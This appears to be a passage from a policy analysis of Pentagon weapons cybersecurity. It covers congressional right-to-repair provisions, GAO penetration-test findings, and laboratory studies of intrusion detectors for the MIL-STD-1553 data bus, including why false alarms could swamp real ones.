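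Contractors opposed a repair mandate in section 828 of the fiscal 2025 bill, and both chambers put repair provisions in their fiscal 2026 bills. Donnelly reports in *Defense contractors fight back against NDAA repair language* that the Senate version would have required Pentagon contracts, with some exceptions, to oblige the company to supply the data needed to operate and sustain the equipment. The House wanted manufacturers to offer the military parts, tools and information on terms like those they give their distributors.

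After heavy lobbying by contractors in late 2025, negotiators removed most of this from the final bill. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that had campaigned for the change, wrote in its *Weekly Spotlight* (2025) that Congress had cut the provisions "in their entirety", while Defense Daily's *‘Right To Repair’ Reforms Mostly Stripped From Final FY ‘26 NDAA* said "mostly". In Fox News' *Trump-backed military right-to-repair plan stripped from Congress’ final defense bill*, an unnamed source blamed Boeing, which signed the agreement with Shift5 in January 2026. If that is true, Boeing resisted a general duty to hand over technical data but was willing to share operational data from one aircraft.

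MeriTalk's *Congress Reaches Deal on FY26 Defense Bill* reported that leaders of the two armed services committees still praised the bill for "the most significant acquisition reforms in a generation". President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*.

The law did include an audit. A spokesperson for the House committee told Fox News that the Pentagon must find out which of its contracts lack data rights it needs, and whether the law or the contract is at fault. It makes sense to answer this before changing the law. Lospinoso's testimony left open whether the "contractual obligations" he mentioned are common, and an audit that also covered operational data would show this.

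The House committee tried again in June 2026, approving its fiscal 2027 bill by 44 votes to 12 with new repair provisions, according to Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026). Lexington said the committee wanted government purpose rights to be the default for all technical data and software in future contracts. That default would replace the much narrower limited rights for companies that had paid for all of their own development. Lexington warned that terabytes of data would automatically go to the Pentagon, which has no central place to keep them.

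The Senate committee took a different approach. IPO's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY2027 NDAA with Military Right-To-Repair Provisions* (2026) describes provisions that would widen access to repair materials, hold contractors accountable for falsely claiming restrictions on data, and let the military hire other companies to do repairs in wartime and contingency operations. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Executive Summary of the FY 27 NDAA* credits the repair provisions to Warren and Republican Senator Tim Sheehy.

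The House default would help with some of the data Lospinoso cares about. If a new contract delivered an interface description with government purpose rights, the Pentagon could give it to an outside company to decode bus traffic. But the default would apply only to future contracts, so it would not help with aircraft the military already flies under old ones. It also would not put recorders on those aircraft.

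The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate had failed to open debate on its own version on 14 July. Robertson (2026), in *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights*, thought the final law would probably include a right to repair. Some intellectual property scholars told him the provisions would protect patents and trade secrets, contrary to the companies' warnings. In September, POGO (2026) expected the two chambers to begin negotiating a joint text. The issue was still contentious on 28 October, when Jovovic (2026), in *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate*, urged lawmakers to weigh the military's need for technical data against companies' fear of losing revenue and control.

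## Whether data must come first and would make weapons secure

### Two lessons from Project Maven

Sankar and Matheny both told the senators about Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing images with AI, but drew different lessons from it. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, Sankar recalled that having algorithms "pointed us to the fact that the data was garbage". He wanted the Pentagon to give AI to its users as early as possible and improve it with them. Matheny was struck by how much work went into cleaning and aligning the data and connecting the networks. He said this was the hard part, not the algorithms.

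The two accounts are compatible, because preparing data can take most of the effort even if nobody knows what preparation the data needs until an algorithm fails on it. Matheny's account supports Lospinoso's description of data work as difficult and "unglamorous", but it doesn't show that the Pentagon must finish that work before using AI.

Maven's engineers had images to work with, but Lospinoso was worried about data that nobody records. Even so, an engineer who tries to build an algorithm to predict bearing failures, for example, soon learns which readings are missing. Sankar's approach would let such attempts guide what the Pentagon collects, while Lospinoso would collect everything first.

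Sankar's own experience gives Lospinoso some support. He said the value of the data people had been throwing away became obvious only when new software arrived. If people can't predict which data will matter, they should keep more than they need today, provided storage is cheap.

Storing data from a 1553 bus is cheap. The bus carries one megabit per second, so a complete recording can't exceed about 450 megabytes an hour, plus the recorder's time stamps. A hundred aircraft each flying 300 hours a year would produce at most 13.5 terabytes a year per bus, which would fit on one large hard drive. Certified recorders, installation and analysts probably cost far more than the storage. Sankar's selective approach makes more sense for cameras and radars, which produce much more data than a bus.

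Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data, made a related complaint to the House Armed Services Committee in July 2023. Gizmodo's *DoD Partners Call for Central Database for Training Military AI* reported his estimate that the military generates around 22 terabytes of data a day. He said much of the Pentagon's data "is being wasted every day" because the department lacks systems to retain and manage it, and he asked for a central repository. A repository would help with data already taken off a vehicle, but it would not contain bus traffic that no recorder captures.

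Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told the same hearing that China was ahead in raw data collection. But he expected censorship and repression to compromise much of that data, so volume alone would not decide the contest.

Sankar, Lospinoso and Wang each emphasised the stage of the work that his own company sells. Wang's company, Scale AI, had won a $250 million Pentagon contract the year before he testified. Matheny had no such product to sell, so his account of Maven is more useful evidence of where the effort goes.

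General-purpose AI models have improved greatly since these hearings, and they may reduce the need for hand-labelled data. They could help an analyst write decoding software or sort maintenance notes, for example, but they would not replace recorders or interface descriptions.

### What the Pentagon's testers found

Lospinoso measured progress on security against GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). The auditors read reports of cybersecurity tests that the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017, mainly on weapons still in development, and interviewed officials from nine programmes. A two-person test team got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams found passwords on the internet because the programmes had installed commercial software and kept its default passwords.

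Changing a default password doesn't require a recording of the data bus, and neither does repairing a flaw that testers have already reported. Yet one programme had fixed only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment. Its officials said they had found a solution but had not put it in place, and blamed contractor error.

GAO's findings on detection are closer to Lospinoso's argument. One test team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing. Another was deliberately "noisy" and still went undiscovered. In several tests, system logs recorded what the testers did, but the operators didn't read them. One intrusion detector correctly identified the testers, but it was always "red", so operators had become used to its warnings. When another team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal.

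This supports Lospinoso's view that people can't keep up with the data by themselves. It also means that collecting data and raising a correct alarm may achieve nothing if the crew has learned to ignore alarms.

Contractors' control of information also made some testing harder. Officials at one test agency could not fully assess a system because parts of its networks and data were proprietary. The system used the contractor's corporate networks, which the testers were not allowed to attack.

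GAO warned that its examples did not apply to every weapon, and programmes may have fixed some flaws before the weapons entered service. But the tests were short and probably missed many vulnerabilities. One team had only 41 hours with a system, while a determined enemy could spend months or years.

### Progress since 2018

Lospinoso told the senators in 2023 that there had been "disconcertingly little progress" since that report, except on new weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) is more positive about the Pentagon's efforts, finding that programmes had better access to expertise and were doing or planning more security tests during development than earlier programmes had.

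But in the same study, GAO found that three of the five programmes it examined had no cybersecurity requirements in their contracts at the time of award. Contractors are responsible only for what a contract contains, so the Pentagon may have to pay extra for security requirements it left out. Lospinoso's description of "great progress" on new weapons was therefore somewhat generous. GAO's follow-up can't settle his harsher judgement of older weapons because it covered weapons in development.

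GAO asked the Army, Navy and Marine Corps to write guidance on putting security requirements into contracts. The Army did so in March 2022. In May 2026, Navy officials said they expected to finish the Navy's guidance, and ensure that the Marine Corps had its own, by the end of fiscal year 2028, more than seven years after GAO asked. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, still listed the Navy's guidance among the matters needing his attention.

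The weapons' security may also become harder to assess. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported GAO's finding that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited the work of the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, the remaining officers had taken on more programmes, often outside their background. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, including in survivability, but it did not identify a weapon with such a shortfall.

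### Tests of intrusion detection

Lospinoso had ruled out redesigning older weapons, and a master's thesis from the Middle East Technical University independently supports that choice. *Use of Hardware Fingerprinting for Intrusion Detection in Avionics Systems* (Babir, 2025) explains that adding security to an old data bus means changing hardware and software and then recertifying the aircraft. An intrusion detector avoids this because it only has to monitor traffic on the bus.

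Researchers have had good results with such detectors in laboratories. *Anomaly Detection for the MIL-STD-1553B Multiplex Data Bus Using an LSTM Autoencoder* (Harlow, Lachine and Roberge, 2024) describes a test of one at the Royal Military College of Canada. The researchers connected simulated aircraft computers to a real 1553 bus and recorded a normal flight, then attached a rogue device and recorded attacks. Four of the five kinds of attack blocked communication on the bus or with a particular computer, and the fifth altered data on its way to a computer.

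Their detector is a neural network that compresses 61 features of the messages into a layer of 15 nodes, then reconstructs the original 61 from those nodes. Because it was trained only on normal traffic, it reconstructs unusual messages badly. If the error for a message exceeds a set threshold, the detector marks the message as anomalous. It groups anomalous messages into a single event until 30 seconds pass without another.

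The detector found all 15 attacks and raised no false alarms, counted by event. In one scenario it placed the start and end of the attack within about six messages. An earlier statistical detector also caught every attack, but its timing was off by 0.38 to 47 seconds, which could leave an investigator with tens of thousands of messages to read.

Fifteen attacks is a small sample, however. Even if they had been randomly selected from the attacks an aircraft might face, detecting all 15 would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 82 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. But the researchers chose the attacks, and most were disruptive enough to be easy to notice. The detector also analysed recordings after the event, so the test is better evidence of its value to investigators than to pilots.

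Babir used more realistic equipment, a helicopter integration laboratory with the same devices and configuration as the aircraft. His detectors examined voltages instead of message content. Small manufacturing differences give even transmitters of the same model slightly different signals, so a detector can identify a device by its signal. In the first experiment, he collected 10,000 signals from each of seven devices, one of which was an unauthorised bus controller.

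The methods that learned from labelled examples classified the devices perfectly, but those examples included signals from the intruder. The methods trained only on legitimate devices had "limited success". Their results are the better guide to wartime performance, because an enemy won't supply samples of its equipment in advance.

Levy and colleagues had also reported detecting every newly attached device, with no false alarms. Their check runs when the aircraft starts, so it has far fewer chances to raise a false alarm than a detector that tests every message in flight.

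### Why most alarms could be false

A detector can be very accurate per message and still raise too many false alarms. A bus carrying 1,000 messages a second, the rate that Harlow and colleagues assumed, would carry 3.6 million an hour. If the detector wrongly flagged one normal message in a million, it would raise 3.6 false alarms an hour.

Suppose a fleet with this detector flies 100,000 hours a year and suffers ten attacks, all of which the detector catches. The crews would get 360,000 false alarms and ten real ones, so only about one alarm in 36,000 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag at most one message in 36 billion. The attack figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever attacks are rare and normal messages are plentiful.

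A 1553 detector might achieve a much lower error rate than one in a million because the traffic is so regular, but the published tests are too small to show it. Babir's test set for the first experiment had about 2,000 signals from each of six legitimate devices. No errors in 12,000 signals is consistent with a true rate of one in 4,000, which would mean a false alarm every four seconds if the detector checked one signal per message on the illustrative bus.

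Engineers could reduce false alarms by requiring several suspicious messages to trigger an alarm, but this would miss the smallest attacks. Rogers and Rasmussen, in *Targeted Detection for Attacks on the MIL−STD−1553 Bus*, warn that a single malicious message can disable a component or engage a weapon.

An enemy might also cause false alarms on purpose. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026), a study of detectors for car networks, considers an attacker who gradually erodes trust in a detector by manipulating harmless messages so that it flags them. GAO's testers had already found operators ignoring a detector that was always red, though no enemy was trying to cause false alarms.

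### What more data would improve

More recordings would help reduce false alarms. Babir notes that researchers struggle to get real 1553 data and mostly rely on simulations or test benches. Recordings from operational aircraft would include the effects of electrical noise, worn parts and unusual manoeuvres, so developers could train a detector to treat these as normal.

Recorded data would also let the Pentagon measure how often a detector is wrong. To show with 95 percent confidence that it raises fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 flight hours, testers would need about 3,000 hours of normal traffic without a false alarm. This is one of the best arguments for Lospinoso's proposal, although a representative sample of aircraft could provide those hours without a recorder on every weapon.

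A detector may not need a large archive to start working. Stan and colleagues found that theirs needed only a very short training period, presumably because bus traffic repeats so often. Longer recordings would still improve the baseline, because a short one would miss rare events such as an emergency landing.

More recordings of normal flights would do little to show whether a detector catches new attacks. To find out, the Pentagon needs testers who invent attacks and try them on real equipment. Shift5's *Detecting Cyber Attacks on DoW Weapons System Platforms* (2025) promotes a detector for the 1553 bus. Before buying it widely, the Pentagon should ask for the detector's false alarms per flight hour and its results against attacks that Shift5 did not design.

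### What detection can't do alone

Even a correct alarm may not stop an attack. In one of the tests GAO reviewed, operators noticed the intrusion attempts and took steps to block them, which the testers easily got around. Responding could be harder on an aircraft, because a pilot may need the computer that is sending false messages.

Detectors can also fail. Babir explains that those based on message patterns can miss an attacker who imitates normal behaviour. A voltage fingerprint can expose a substitute device, but not a legitimate computer running malicious software, because the transmitter is still the right one. He recommends combining several methods.

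Patching removes the weakness itself, but it is slow on weapons. The Intercept (2018) quoted GAO's finding that one programme needed months to apply patches that were due within three weeks, because of the testing required. Better data might help a programme decide which patches matter most, but it wouldn't shorten the safety tests.

Levy and colleagues conclude that common protections such as firewalls and access control don't suit the 1553 bus. This weakens Lospinoso's proposal to transfer the methods of office networks to weapons. Those methods can still protect the radios, maintenance laptops and other computers through which an attacker might reach the bus, and GAO found many weak passwords to fix on such equipment.

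Lospinoso's claim that observability is "the first step" is therefore too strong. Dempsey and Grotto (2025), in *The Pentagon's Operational Technology Problem*, say that all cybersecurity should begin with an inventory of devices and their connections. They were writing about the utilities that serve military bases, but the advice also applies to aircraft. A programme could list its computers, change default passwords and repair known flaws while it waited for recorders. It would still need observability to find intruders who got in anyway.

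### Whether Pentagon reforms reach the weapons

Since the hearing, the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, has worked on a "data economy" for the department, and the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy included orders on data. Such measures can open up databases that officials or contractors do not share, but they make bus traffic available only if they also lead programmes to install recorders.

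When Manchin praised the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office for improving the department's data, Lospinoso agreed that data architecture and access needed work. But he asked the senators not to forget the "computers that don't look like computers" inside weapons.

The Pentagon's main programme for contractor cybersecurity does not cover those computers. Dempsey and Grotto write that the programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, checks that contractors protect sensitive military information on their own IT networks. A company could pass while the aircraft it builds still accepts unauthenticated messages on its data bus. The contract guidance that the Navy expects to finish in 2028 would apply to the weapons themselves. GAO asked for the guidance to cover cybersecurity requirements and ways to verify them, but did not ask the Navy to make programmes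 record their operational data.
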